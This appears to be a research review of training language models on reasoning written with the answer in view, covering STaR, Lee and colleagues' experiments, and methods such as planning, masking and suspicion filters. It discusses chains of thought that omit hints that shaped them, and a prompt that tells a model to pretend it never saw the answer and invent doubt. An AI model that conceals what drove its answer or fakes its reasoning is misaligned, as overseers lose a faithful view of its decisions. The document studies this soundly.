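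Hint experiments mostly measure whether the chain of thought reports what influenced the answer, not what the model does differently when it sees the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these experiments overstate how unfaithful chains are. According to *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a model has to write down results it will need later, such as that hexadecimal 66666 is 419,430 in decimal. A hint, by contrast, can bias the reasoning throughout without the model needing to mention it.

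That is a fair objection to treating every unmentioned hint as deception, and it also applies to treating one as a sign of unsound reasoning. A chain that leaves out the hint can consist entirely of valid steps, and the chain about the raven mentioned the note but still reached the wrong answer. Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning written after a decision can still be faithful, though it can be unfaithful in more ways.

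Giving a model a wrong answer is one way to tell a real justification from an empty one. Let f be the share of wrong suggestions that a model endorses, and suppose that it endorses every right one. By Bayes' rule, its endorsement then multiplies the odds that a suggestion is right by 1/f. With Tulu's rates after reasoning, this factor is about 100 for arithmetic and only 1.5 for knowledge questions. In the cosine problem, the model went along with whatever the user suggested, so f is close to 1 and its agreement is almost no evidence that the suggestion is right. Tulu could already answer the arithmetic and knowledge questions alone, so f is probably higher on the hard problems for which a developer would most want to supply the answer.

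A low f shows that the model's agreement is evidence that an answer is right, but a model can reject every wrong answer and still justify the right one with bad reasoning. Detecting this requires checking each step, as the Lean compiler does for formal proofs. For ordinary text, there is some indirect evidence. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that chains contained more flaws when the model committed to an answer before completing its reasoning. This is a correlation, and the models chose those answers themselves rather than being given them. A more direct test would give a model right and wrong answers to the same hard problems, and have someone mark each step without knowing the correct answer or the one the model was given.

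## What happens when models are trained on reasoning written with the answer in view?

Training a model on answer-conditioned chains can make it much worse at solving problems on its own, even if every chain ends in the correct answer. Lee and colleagues found that one strong model lost 16 percentage points, mostly because of chains that state the answer before deriving it. The 2022 paper that introduced this kind of training reported gains, but it started from a far weaker model, and answer-conditioned chains made up only a small share of its training data.

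### The self-taught reasoner

The self-taught reasoner comes from *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Zelikman and colleagues wanted a model to learn step-by-step reasoning from questions and answers alone, without thousands of human-written solutions. They took GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and repeated this loop:

1. The model sees a few worked examples and attempts every training question, writing a chain and then an answer.
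2. A program keeps the chains that reach the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now marks the correct answer, and the model writes another chain in the same style. The program keeps this chain if it ends in the marked answer.
4. The program deletes the hint, so the chain looks as if the model had written it unaided.
5. A fresh copy of the original model trains on all the kept chains and makes the next round of attempts.

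Without step 3, the model trains only on questions it can already answer, and it stops improving once it solves no new ones. Zelikman and colleagues called this step rationalization. They expected that a model that knows the answer could reason backward to a useful chain of reasoning. The table compares the loop with and without rationalization.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
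| Trained on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the training loop. On CommonsenseQA, the hints added 3.7 points, or about 45 of 1,221 questions, which is roughly two standard errors. On GSM8K, they added about eight problems out of 1,319, which could easily be due to chance. The GSM8K version with hints also ran for ten more rounds.

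The hints had their clearest effect on addition. After one round of training with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. Addition suits this method unusually well. The working goes column by column and each line contains digits of the final sum, so a model given the sum can copy part of every line. Wrong working also tends to produce a wrong sum, so the filter removes many bad chains.

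The filter is much weaker on CommonsenseQA, where a random guess is right one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers with poor arguments behind them. In one common pattern, the model wrote that the answer must have whatever property the question mentioned, then claimed that its chosen option had that property without explaining why. They also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank chains, and the workers preferred the trained model's chains to the untrained model's. But this test did not compare training with and without hints, so it can't show whether the hints made the steps better or worse.

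Some later researchers dropped the hints. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sampled many varied attempts per problem from Google's PaLM 2 models and trained the models on the successful ones. They report, without figures, that showing the answer in preliminary experiments led to substantially more chains with a right answer and incorrect reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had rejected varied sampling because, with GPT-J, it also produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and worse models. The strength of the model may explain the disagreement. Phan and colleagues, who also used PaLM 2, suggest that a stronger model is more likely to write good chains from the start.

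Hints also don't ensure that the model finds a chain for every question. When Phan and colleagues ran the self-taught reasoner on GSM8K, it ended without a successful chain for about a fifth of the training questions.

### Two sets of chains for the same problems

In STaR, adding hints gives the model both new chains and new, harder problems. Lee and colleagues separated these two changes. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, write chains for mathematics problems under two prompts. The answer-blind prompt asked it to solve the problem. The answer-conditioned prompt added the correct answer and asked for the reasoning that reaches it. The model wrote two chains per problem under each prompt, and a program kept the first one with a correct final answer.

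Lee and colleagues then kept only the 935 problems that had a correct chain under both prompts. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the blind chains and another on the answer-conditioned chains, using the same problems and settings for both. The training prompts contained only the question, and every chain had passed the same filter.

They tested both copies without supplying answers. MATH-500 is the set of 500 competition problems mentioned at the start, Minerva is another mathematics benchmark, and AIME is a difficult American high-school competition, from which they used 60 problems from 2024 and 2025. The scores are averages over three training runs.

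| Test | Trained on blind chains | Trained on answer-conditioned chains | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| Minerva | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| AIME | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

The gap on MATH-500 is stable, at between 15.6 and 16.6 points in each run. In one run, the copy trained on blind chains solved 86 problems that the other copy missed, and missed 8 that the other copy solved.

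On problems where both copies finished their reasoning, the gap was between 7.3 and 9.5 points, so wrong answers account for about half of the total loss. Most of the rest seems to come from problems where the answer-conditioned copy failed to produce an answer within its limit of 32,768 tokens.

The answer-conditioned chains were also shorter, by about 5,800 characters on average, and a model might learn less from shorter chains. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut the blind chains to the length of their counterparts and trained a model on them. It scored 95.0%, so length can't explain the loss.

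The harm also appeared in programming, where the "answer" was a complete reference solution and a chain passed the filter if its program passed the tests. Lee and colleagues trained on 379 matched problems. On MBPP+, a set of Python exercises, the copy trained on blind chains solved 68.3%, and the copy trained on chains written with the solution in view solved 58.8%. Controlling for length again made almost no difference. The gap on a second programming test, HumanEval+, was similar, but at 1.6 standard errors it could be due to chance. With the reference solution in the prompt, 92% of chains repeated a fragment of it word for word in the reasoning, compared with 12% of the blind chains.

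Training on answer-conditioned chains can also hurt a model that didn't write them. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points on MATH-500 when the chains came from an Nvidia model, and 10.2 when they came from GLM-Z1-9B, a model from another family. Results varied much more between runs when the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was trained on Qwen3-8B's chains. The average loss was 6.9 points, but of the three runs, one lost 16.8 points, one lost 4.0 and one gained 0.2.

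One limitation is that Qwen3-8B had almost no room to improve. It scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any fine-tuning, and training on blind chains only kept it at that level. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a weaker model, started at 79.6% and reached 89.7% with blind chains and 82.4% with answer-conditioned ones. The answer-conditioned chains did improve this model, but only by 2.8 points, compared with 10.1 for the blind chains.

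### Announcing the answer before deriving it

Lee and colleagues suspected that the damage came from chains that open with the conclusion. They measured how often this happened with the answer-first rate, the share of chains that state the final answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was about 26% for blind chains and 47% for answer-conditioned chains. The answer typically first appeared 59% of the way through a blind chain and 30% of the way through an answer-conditioned one.

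A chain may state the answer early because the problem is easy and the model solves it quickly, then spends the rest of the chain checking, rather than because the model is rationalizing. When the answer-conditioned chain stated the answer early, the blind chain for the same problem also did so in 49% of cases. So if early-answer chains turned out to be bad training data, the cause might be the problems rather than the chains.

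To rule this out, Lee and colleagues split the 935 problems by whether the answer-conditioned chain stated the answer early or late. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each group, and two more copies on the blind chains for the same two groups of problems. These are the MATH-500 scores from one run:

| Problems, grouped by their answer-conditioned chain | Trained on answer-conditioned chains | Trained on blind chains |
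|---|---|---|
| Answer stated early (438) | 64.2% | 94.0% |
| Answer stated late (497) | 86.2% | 94.8% |

The two groups of problems were almost equally good for training when the chains were blind. With answer-conditioned chains, the early group did 22 points worse than the late group. Subtracting the small difference between the blind copies isolates the effect of the chains:

(86.2 − 64.2) − (94.8 − 94.0) = 21.2 points.

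The average over three runs was 16.9 points. Training on chains that stated the answer late still lowered the score by 8.6 points compared with training on blind chains. The copy trained on early-answer chains also failed to finish more often, giving no readable answer to 15.4% of the test problems, compared with 1.6% for the copy trained on late-answer chains.

A further test narrowed the cause to a single line. Lee and colleagues deleted only the line where the answer first appeared in each early-answer chain, typically about 300 characters, or 1.4% of the chain, and trained again. The score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, which closed 83% of the gap to the blind chains.

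This result is surprising because the teacher wrote all of the remaining text with the answer in view. If the student had learned many bad steps from that text, deleting one line should not have helped so much. The student seems mainly to have learned to state an answer before working it out. This is easy for the teacher, which has the answer in its prompt, but the student has only the question and must guess. Its reasoning then comes too late to help choose the answer, as in the early experiments with PaLM.

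The student's behaviour partly supports this explanation. On MATH-500, 49% of the chains from the copy trained on answer-conditioned data stated their answer in the first 20% of the text, compared with 37% from the copy trained on blind data. The answer-conditioned copy did this in 74% of its wrong chains and 45% of its right ones. But its chains were longer, so the first 20% contained more text. When the cutoff is a fixed number of characters and only problems of similar difficulty are compared, the gap between the two copies shrinks to between 2 and 4 points.

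The student became worse at solving problems, but Lee and colleagues did not grade the steps in either set of chains, so their experiment does not show whether the training chains contained more invalid steps.

### Showing the answer or asking for a justification

The harmful prompt included both the answer and an instruction to write reasoning that reaches it. To separate their effects, Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt and changed the instruction.

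When Lee and colleagues asked the model to derive the result from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the 16.2-point loss on MATH-500 shrank by about two-thirds. With neutral wording, which showed the answer without asking the model to justify it, the loss was about 1 point. That remaining loss may not be real, because they trained the neutral versions with a slightly different memory setting, and a blind copy trained with that setting also scored about a point differently.

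So asking the model to justify the answer did far more harm than showing it the answer. This fits the pilot by Ling and colleagues, who kept their request the same and found almost no change in the reasoning chains.

The reason the "derive first" instruction did worse than neutral wording is less obvious. The instruction tells the model to hold back an answer it can see, and *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that such instructions can increase the answer's influence on the reasoning.

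Even the neutral prompt did not beat blind generation. There is little reason to expect it to on problems the model can already solve, because keeping only the blind chains that reach the correct answer already makes perfect use of that answer. A prompt that shows the answer is worth considering only for problems where blind attempts fail.

### Predicting the loss before training

Measuring the answer-first rate requires only a sample of chains and the known answers. Lee and colleagues tested whether it could predict the damage. For eight models, they calculated how many points the rate rose when the prompt supplied the answer. They then trained one copy of each model on its own blind chains and another on its own answer-conditioned chains, and compared the two copies on MATH-500.

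| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Before training | Blind chains | Answer-conditioned chains | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 |
| Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 |
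| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 |

The two quantities have a correlation of 0.96. For four of the models, Lee and colleagues recorded a prediction before they saw the result. They predicted a loss of 17.4 points for Nemotron-8B and observed 17.6. Their worst prediction was for Qwen3-1.7B, where they predicted a loss of 24.4 points and observed 29.8.

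Stronger models tended to lose more, which alone could have produced the pattern, but the correlation was still 0.91 after adjusting for accuracy before training. The split between early-answer and late-answer chains is better evidence that the early answers cause the loss, because those chains come from a single model.

Eight models is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Six of the eight results come from single training runs. The largest model has 14 billion parameters, and all eight went through the same training recipe. Lee and colleagues excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise in its answer-first rate. Both copies' scores fell below 5% after training, so comparing them couldn't show the effect of the supplied answers. We don't know whether much larger models, or models trained by reinforcement learning instead of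 imitation, would lose as much.

The rate predicts only the extra loss from showing the answer. In the last row, the Llama-based model behaved almost the same way when shown the answer, and answer-conditioning lowered its score by only 1.2 points. But fine-tuning on its own blind chains had already lowered its score by 12 points.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, also found mixed results from training on blind, filtered chains. They applied a version of STaR without hints to six Llama and Qwen models, and accuracy on competition mathematics changed by anywhere from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 3.7. They argue that training a model only on its successes can also make it overconfident. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B, whose average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 9 to 27 points, although most of the other models changed little.

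### Why did hints help GPT-J?

Lee and colleagues also tested the hint as STaR uses it, giving the answer only for problems the model fails. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the successful chains it wrote without seeing the answer, and another on those chains plus chains written with the answer in view for the problems it had failed. The first copy scored 95.2% on MATH-500 and the second 91.2%, even though the extra chains covered new problems and had all passed the filter. Adding such chains lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score by 1.5 points.

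The rescued chains made up 46% of the larger training set for Qwen3-8B. If the harm were proportional to their share, the full loss of 16.2 points would shrink to about 7.4. The observed loss was a little over half that amount, perhaps because the model also learned from the new problems. Zelikman and colleagues introduced the hints to get this benefit.

In STaR itself, several conditions favoured the benefit over the harm:

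- GPT-J was a very weak reasoner. It solved 3% of GSM8K problems with worked examples in its prompt, so it had a great deal to learn from additional problems and no strong habits of careful derivation to lose.
- Few of the training chains used hints. They were about 10% of the CommonsenseQA chains and under 2% of the GSM8K chains.
- The hint was a mark beside the correct answer, and the prompt asked for reasoning in the same style as before. That is closer to Lee and colleagues' neutral wording than to their request to reach a given answer.
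- The clearest gain in final accuracy was on a multiple-choice test with short chains, where there is little derivation for an early answer to replace.

The two results are therefore compatible, but no one has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say which matters most. The newer evidence is more relevant to a model that already reasons well. It suggests that when such a model fails a problem, asking it to justify the correct answer and training on the result does more harm than leaving the problem out.

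### When accuracy hides the damage

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues found no harm to multiple-choice scores from training on answer-conditioned chains. On GPQA-Diamond, the copy of Qwen3-8B trained on blind chains scored 37.6% and the copy trained on answer-conditioned chains scored 40.2%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 54.8% and 54.0%. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Their explanation is that a model answering such questions selects an option and needs little derivation.

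But both copies had trained on mathematics chains, so the result shows only that a bad habit learned from mathematics did not lower scores on these tests. It doesn't show that answer-conditioned explanations of multiple-choice questions are safe training data, and final-answer accuracy may be the wrong measure of that.

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, examined the reasoning steps as well as the answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on a much larger DeepSeek model's explanations of American medical licensing questions. The DeepSeek model first answered without seeing the correct option, and they kept the explanations that reached it. When this didn't produce enough explanations, they showed the model the correct option and prompted it to reason toward that option. Only 870 of the 20,356 explanations (4.3%) came from this second round.

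The training raised answer accuracy from 72.9% to 76.3% with one answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.1% with a vote over 64 attempts, but the reasoning steps got worse. Another model judged each step separately, with instructions to ignore style and confidence, and the share it flagged as containing a factual error rose from 31% to 50%. Two clinical experts, who labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, each found an increase of about 13 percentage points.

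On one question, the model chose the correct option both before and after training, but one step of its reasoning after training treated an impaired ability to dilute urine as an impaired ability to concentrate it. Even among questions that both versions answered correctly, the reasoning error rate rose from 22% to 38% after training.

Jiang and colleagues then trained another copy without the 870 answer-conditioned explanations, which made up 4.3% of the training data. On 500 questions, the average increase in step errors fell by about a quarter, from 16.0 points to 11.8, while accuracy stayed at 76%. Seeing the answer may not explain all of this drop, because the removed explanations were also for the questions the teacher found hardest, and hard questions may produce more errors however the teacher approaches them.

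The other three quarters of the increase remained when all the explanations were answer-blind. Jiang and colleagues think the student learned to write like an expert without having the knowledge to get each claim right. Neither a correctness filter nor hiding the answer from the teacher can prevent this. The student also didn't pick up the habit that Lee and colleagues describe. After training, it was less committed to an answer before it began reasoning, and it backtracked slightly more often. There were few answer-conditioned examples, so it may not have seen enough to copy the habit.

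In the mathematics experiment, training on answer-conditioned chains made the student worse at finding answers, but no one graded the steps. In the medical experiment, it made the steps less accurate but left the answers as good as before.

### Learning from chains with wrong answers

If correct chains can be bad training data, incorrect ones can also be useful. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had a 27B version of Google's Gemma write 64 solutions to each training problem. They built one training set from solutions with right final answers and another from solutions with wrong ones, and compared both with human-written solutions. These are the results for a small student, Gemma-2-2B:

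| Training solutions | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 17% | 29% | – |
| Written by Gemma, wrong answer | 19% | 40% | 16% |
| Written by Gemma, right answer | 23% | 38% | 36% |

On both mathematics tests, the student did better after training on solutions that all ended in wrong answers than after training on correct solutions written by humans. Correct answers mattered much more in Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach an exact target. No human solutions were available for Countdown.

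Chandra and colleagues give two reasons why the wrong solutions are useful. One is that most of their steps may be fine, since a single arithmetic slip can make the answer wrong. To test how far this goes, they had Gemma write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with solutions that had right answers. The student, which scored 12% on MATH-500 before training, scored 18% when a quarter of the set was thoroughly flawed, 14% when half was, and 8% when all of it was. Pervasively wrong reasoning therefore did much more damage than wrong answers, which did little.

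Some solutions with right answers also had flawed reasoning. One problem asks how many four-course programs a student can choose from six courses, if the program must include English and at least one of two mathematics courses. Gemma counted each of the three programs that contain both mathematics courses three times and missed the six that contain only one, but still got the correct total of 9. In a sample of ten Gemma solutions with right answers, Chandra and colleagues judged four to be fundamentally flawed.

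Their other reason is that a student learns more easily from text that resembles its own. They asked Gemma to paraphrase the human solutions without changing the content, then trained a 9B student on the paraphrases. It scored 37% on MATH-500, compared with 30% when trained on the original wording and 34% when trained on Gemma's own correct solutions.

Something similar may contribute to the loss that Lee and colleagues measured. Qwen3-8B wrote both sets of chains, but a model that sees only the question is unlikely to state the answer before solving the problem. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they did find that training on a dataset's reference solutions gave 90.8% on MATH-500. That was below the result of training on the model's own blind chains but well above that of training on its answer-conditioned ones. The comparison is loose because the reference solutions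 covered a larger set of tasks.

The students that gained from wrong solutions were weak. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already solved 53% of MATH-500 before training, gained little on the two mathematics tests from any of the three kinds of solution. Each score is the best that the student reached at any point in training, which overstates the performance of all of them.

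## Can the model be stopped from working backward from the answer?

Telling a model to hide an answer it can see does little to stop it from using that answer. Three other approaches look more promising: having the model plan its steps before it reasons, discarding reasoning that jumps to the answer, and replacing the answer with a hint about the method. Models trained on the reasoning produced by each approach scored higher, but few of the experiments checked whether the steps were sound.

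### Measuring dependence on the answer

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Guangyue Peng and colleagues started with 10,000 questions that people had asked chatbots. Qwen3-Max, a large Alibaba model, wrote a polished response to each, so the "answer" here is a whole piece of writing rather than a number or a multiple-choice option. Given the question and the response, a 4-billion-parameter model then wrote reasoning that could have led from one to the other.

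Peng and colleagues measure how much the reasoning depends on the response in three ways. Word overlap, which they call lexical anchoring, is the share of the response's own vocabulary that turns up in the reasoning. It ignores words like "the" and words already in the question:

overlap = Σ idf(w) · min(n_c(w), n_a(w)) / Σ idf(w) · n_a(w).

Here n_c(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in the chain c, n_a(w) is the same count for the response a, and idf(w) is a weight that is larger for rarer words.

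The drop in uncertainty, or trajectory anchoring, compares how sure a model is of the next word with and without the response in its prompt. If H is the entropy of its prediction, then

drop = average over t of [H(next word | q, c up to t) − H(next word | q, a, c up to t)].

Suppose a chain for the reverse-prime problem has reached the words "let us test". A model without the answer might give two numbers equal probability of coming next, which is one bit of uncertainty. A model given the answer, 79, puts all the probability on 79 and has zero bits of uncertainty, so the difference at this position is one bit. To save computation, Peng and colleagues take the difference at only five points in each chain.

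Recoverability, or probabilistic anchoring, is how far the chain gives the response away. If ℓ is the average log-probability that a model assigns to each word of the response, then

recoverability = [ℓ(a | q, c) − ℓ(a | q)] / [−ℓ(a | q)].

The score is 0 if the chain doesn't help the model predict the response, and 1 if it makes the response certain. A low score isn't always a good sign, because a sound derivation should make its conclusion easy to predict. For example, any complete chain for the reverse-prime problem would score close to 1.

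None of these measures tests whether a step is valid.

### Telling the model to hide the answer

The neutral prompt asked for a detailed explanation of how one gets to the response. A second prompt added, three times over, that the explanation must not reveal or hint at anything in the response. A harsher version threatened that a model that leaked it would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler". Lower scores mean less dependence:

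| Prompt | Word overlap | Drop in uncertainty | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the response | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide it, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Plan the steps first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

When the model had to hide the answer, it borrowed slightly fewer words from it, but the answer had more influence on what it wrote next. That influence, measured as a drop in uncertainty, rose by about 10%, from 0.315 to 0.347, compared with 0.023 for chains written without seeing the answer. On a scale that sets those chains at 0 and the median of the four methods at 50, the scores are 47.5 and 52.5, evenly spaced around 50 because the median falls midway between them.

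Peng and colleagues explain the rise by analogy with a person trying not to think of a white bear, who has to keep checking for the thought and so keeps it in mind. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this an ironic process. A model told not to reveal a response might likewise have to keep consulting it to know what to avoid.

The analogy is a hypothesis that they leave to future work to test. If it holds, a model told to hide the response should attend to it more while writing, and the model's internal activity should contain stronger traces of it.

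The effect is also fragile. An earlier version of the research used a measure based on how uncertainty varied along the chain, which also seemed to show that hiding the response backfired. After recalibration against blind chains, the neutral prompt scored 10.9 and the hiding prompt 10.7, and Peng and colleagues dropped the measure. On the current measure, the score on Qwen3-8B rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, and the threat produced a smaller rise than the plain instruction. Two model judges disagreed about the direction. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the chains from the hiding prompt as slightly more dependent on the response than neutral ones, and GPT-5.4 rated them as slightly less dependent.

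There may also be a simpler explanation. Once a chain has stated the main point of the response, the response adds little that the model can't already read in the chain. If the chain withholds that point, the response stays informative for longer, so the drop in uncertainty would be larger even if the model consulted the response no more than before. The hiding prompt also left out some of the neutral wording, including a request for "logical connections" between steps, so the ban on hints was not the only change.

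### Planning the steps first

Instead of telling the model what to avoid, Peng and colleagues propose having it first write a numbered plan of roughly six to twelve steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short description of the operation without its result. For example, the plan may include "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes a paragraph of reasoning for each step. It can see the response throughout.

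For the reverse-prime problem, a plan might be to work out which last digits rule out a reversed number, use this to exclude whole ranges, and test the remaining numbers from largest to smallest. This would push the model toward the short argument it missed. But a plan can describe an operation and still give away the answer, as "Exclude the numbers from 80 to 99" does.

Peng and colleagues prove a limit on such leaks. If a plan has n steps and eight possible tags, the tags can carry at most n·log₂ 8 = 3n bits about the response, and the descriptions can reveal more. For a ten-step plan, the tags can carry up to 30 bits, which is small compared with a whole written response but more than enough to encode a contest answer between 0 and 999, which takes at most 10 bits. The limit also covers only the plan, and the model can still draw on the response when it writes the reasoning.

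On all three measures, planning reduced dependence far more than hiding the response did. To see whether that makes better training data, Peng and colleagues had a 235B Qwen model write chains for 100,000 chat questions under each prompt, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on ArenaHard (difficult user requests), MultiChallenge (long conversations) and AIME 2025:

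| Training chains | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.0 |
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Hide the response | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| Hide it, with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Plan first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Plan first, specially trained teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Planning helped on every test here. Hiding the response hurt in long conversations but helped slightly on ArenaHard and on two other tests of emotional intelligence and instruction-following. So a larger drop in uncertainty did not consistently go with worse training data.

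Some of the gain in the last row may come from a stronger model's reasoning rather than from planning, because the teacher had trained on plans that the 235B model extracted from Qwen3-Max's reasoning. Planning still seems to matter, since the ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2, close to the neutral result, when the model mixed the plan into the reasoning instead of finishing the plan first.

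### What caused the fall on AIME?

Qwen3-8B's score on AIME fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after it trained on the neutral chains. Peng and colleagues argue that reasoning written with the response in view taught the model a confident, linear style that fails when the model has to find the answer itself.

The experiment can't establish this, because no model in the AIME test was trained on chains written for the same questions by a model that hadn't seen the answers. As Peng and colleagues point out, the training questions came from general chat and included little competition mathematics. The chains were probably also short. The 4B model's chains under the neutral prompt averaged about 380 tokens, while a reasoning model may use thousands on one AIME problem. Training on 100,000 short explanations of chat responses could weaken a model's mathematics whether or not the model that wrote them had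 seen the responses.

Comparing the prompts is more informative because every model trained on the same questions. The planning prompt raised the AIME score by 6.7 points, or two problems out of 30, over the neutral prompt. But on Qwen3-32B, both prompts led to the same score, 56.7%.

Peng and colleagues included blind reasoning in a smaller comparison, with 16,000 examples and only ArenaHard as the test. Blind chains scored 45.2 and neutral chains 44.0, so seeing the response lowered the score by about one point. The best of three blind attempts, chosen by the teacher, scored 46.7, and chains with a plan scored 48.2. When they repeated the comparison with another company's model as teacher and judge, planning beat the best of three by only 0.4 points. So on open-ended requests, seeing the response can help if the model plans first. No such comparison exists for the mathematics scores.

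### Why did "derive first" help?

Lee and colleagues recovered most of their loss by telling the model to derive the result before revealing it. This seems to conflict with the results on hiding the response, but differences between the two experiments could explain it.

A model can easily hold back an answer that is just a number. In the reverse-prime problem, it can do all the work before writing 79 in the last line. But when the answer is a whole response, it contains most of the facts and arguments that the reasoning needs, so a model that isn't allowed to hint at any of it has to avoid the substance of its own reasoning.

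The instructions also affected the order of the text differently. "Derive first" directly forbids announcing the answer early, a habit that caused much of the loss. The ban on hints specifies what to leave out, but not how to reach the conclusion.

The two teams also made different comparisons and measured different outcomes. "Derive first" helped only when compared with asking the model to justify the answer. It did worse than neutral wording, as hiding the response did in Peng and colleagues' measure of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues scored how well the student solved problems, while the supposed backfire is a change in how predictable the chains are. Both results fit the view that telling the model to conceal the answer works better than asking it to justify the answer, but no better than just showing it.

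### Pretending not to know, and masking the numbers

Some developers have still told the model to hide that it was given the answer. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) wanted to teach a model to check its work and try again. They collected its right and wrong attempts at each question, added its comments on them, and joined them into long chains that end with a right attempt. For questions that were too hard for Qwen2.5-7B, they added the answer to the prompt with the instruction "Pretend you did not see this and instead reason to this answer."

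In the paper's example, a line through one focus of the ellipse x²/25 + y²/9 = 1 meets the curve at P and Q, and the model must find the perimeter of the triangle formed by P, Q and the other focus. The answer is 20, because the distances from P to the two foci add up to 10, and so do the distances from Q. The prompt suggests that, instead of mentioning the hint, the model should write that something "does not feel right" and try again. This asks the model to invent a doubt. A filter then removes every chain that contains the word "hint", but a chain that works backward from the answer without using that word still passes.

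After further reinforcement learning, the model averaged 42.1% on four mathematics and science tests with 1,000 training examples and 40.6% with 10,000. It averaged 38.0% with reinforcement learning alone. Sprague and colleagues did not train a version without the hinted attempts, so the gain may come entirely from the checking and retrying.

Masking the numbers in a written solution leaves the model less to copy. *OpenMathInstruct-1* (2024), a set of 1.8 million solutions to mathematics problems, drew its problems from two collections that come with written solutions. A model solved considerably more of the problems with the written solution in its prompt, but it could copy the intermediate results or the final answer. To address this, *OpenMathInstruct-1* used a model to replace the numbers in the intermediate calculations with symbols. For "What is 15% of 80?", a masked solution might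 be "convert 15% to a decimal, M, then multiply M by 80 to get N".

Like the step plans, the masked solution keeps the operations and removes their results. But here the writer of the new solution no longer sees the results, so it has to do the arithmetic. It doesn't have to find the method, because the masked solution still contains it.

### Repairing failed chains and filtering them

Other methods show the model the answer only for problems it often fails to solve without it. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B attempt 919 older AIME problems 30 times each. For problems it solved fewer than 15 times, they put the answer in the prompt and asked for 30 more reasoning chains. For problems it solved at most once, they also tried to repair failed chains.

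To repair a chain, the program finds the point in the first third where the model's uncertainty rises most sharply, goes back one step, and has the model continue from there while it can see the answer. This is similar to the recovery test by Hossain and colleagues, except that the repaired chains are used to train another model.

Such chains may jump to the answer, so Zhang and colleagues score every step sₜ by a "suspicion ratio":

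Rₜ = perplexity(sₜ) / [−log P(a | q, s₁ … sₜ) + 0.01].

A step scores high when it is surprising given what came before, which raises its perplexity, and leaves the answer almost certain, which brings the denominator close to zero. A step with a perplexity of 5 that leaves −log P at 0.04 scores 100, while an ordinary step with a perplexity of 1.5 that leaves it at 2 scores about 0.75. The filter ignores the last two steps, where a chain normally states its answer, and discards the 20% of chains with the highest peak scores. A real insight can also be surprising and make the answer almost certain, so the filter will discard some good chains.

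Qwen2.5-14B averaged 58.9% on five tests after training on the full set. Another copy, trained on blind chains from an equal number of attempts, averaged 51.1%. On AIME 2024, the model scored 54.0% with the filter and 42.1% without it, a difference of between three and four problems out of 30. The published error margins include variation between repeated answers from one trained model, but not variation between training runs.

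Even without the filter, the average was 54.2%, still above the blind chains. Lee and colleagues saw a loss when they added such chains, but their student was already near the top of its test. The student here was weaker than its teacher and had much to learn from hard problems. Repaired chains also begin with reasoning written without the answer, so the answer can't appear at the start. Zhang and colleagues introduced the harder chains in stages, and mixing everything together lowered the AIME 2024 score to 43.3%.

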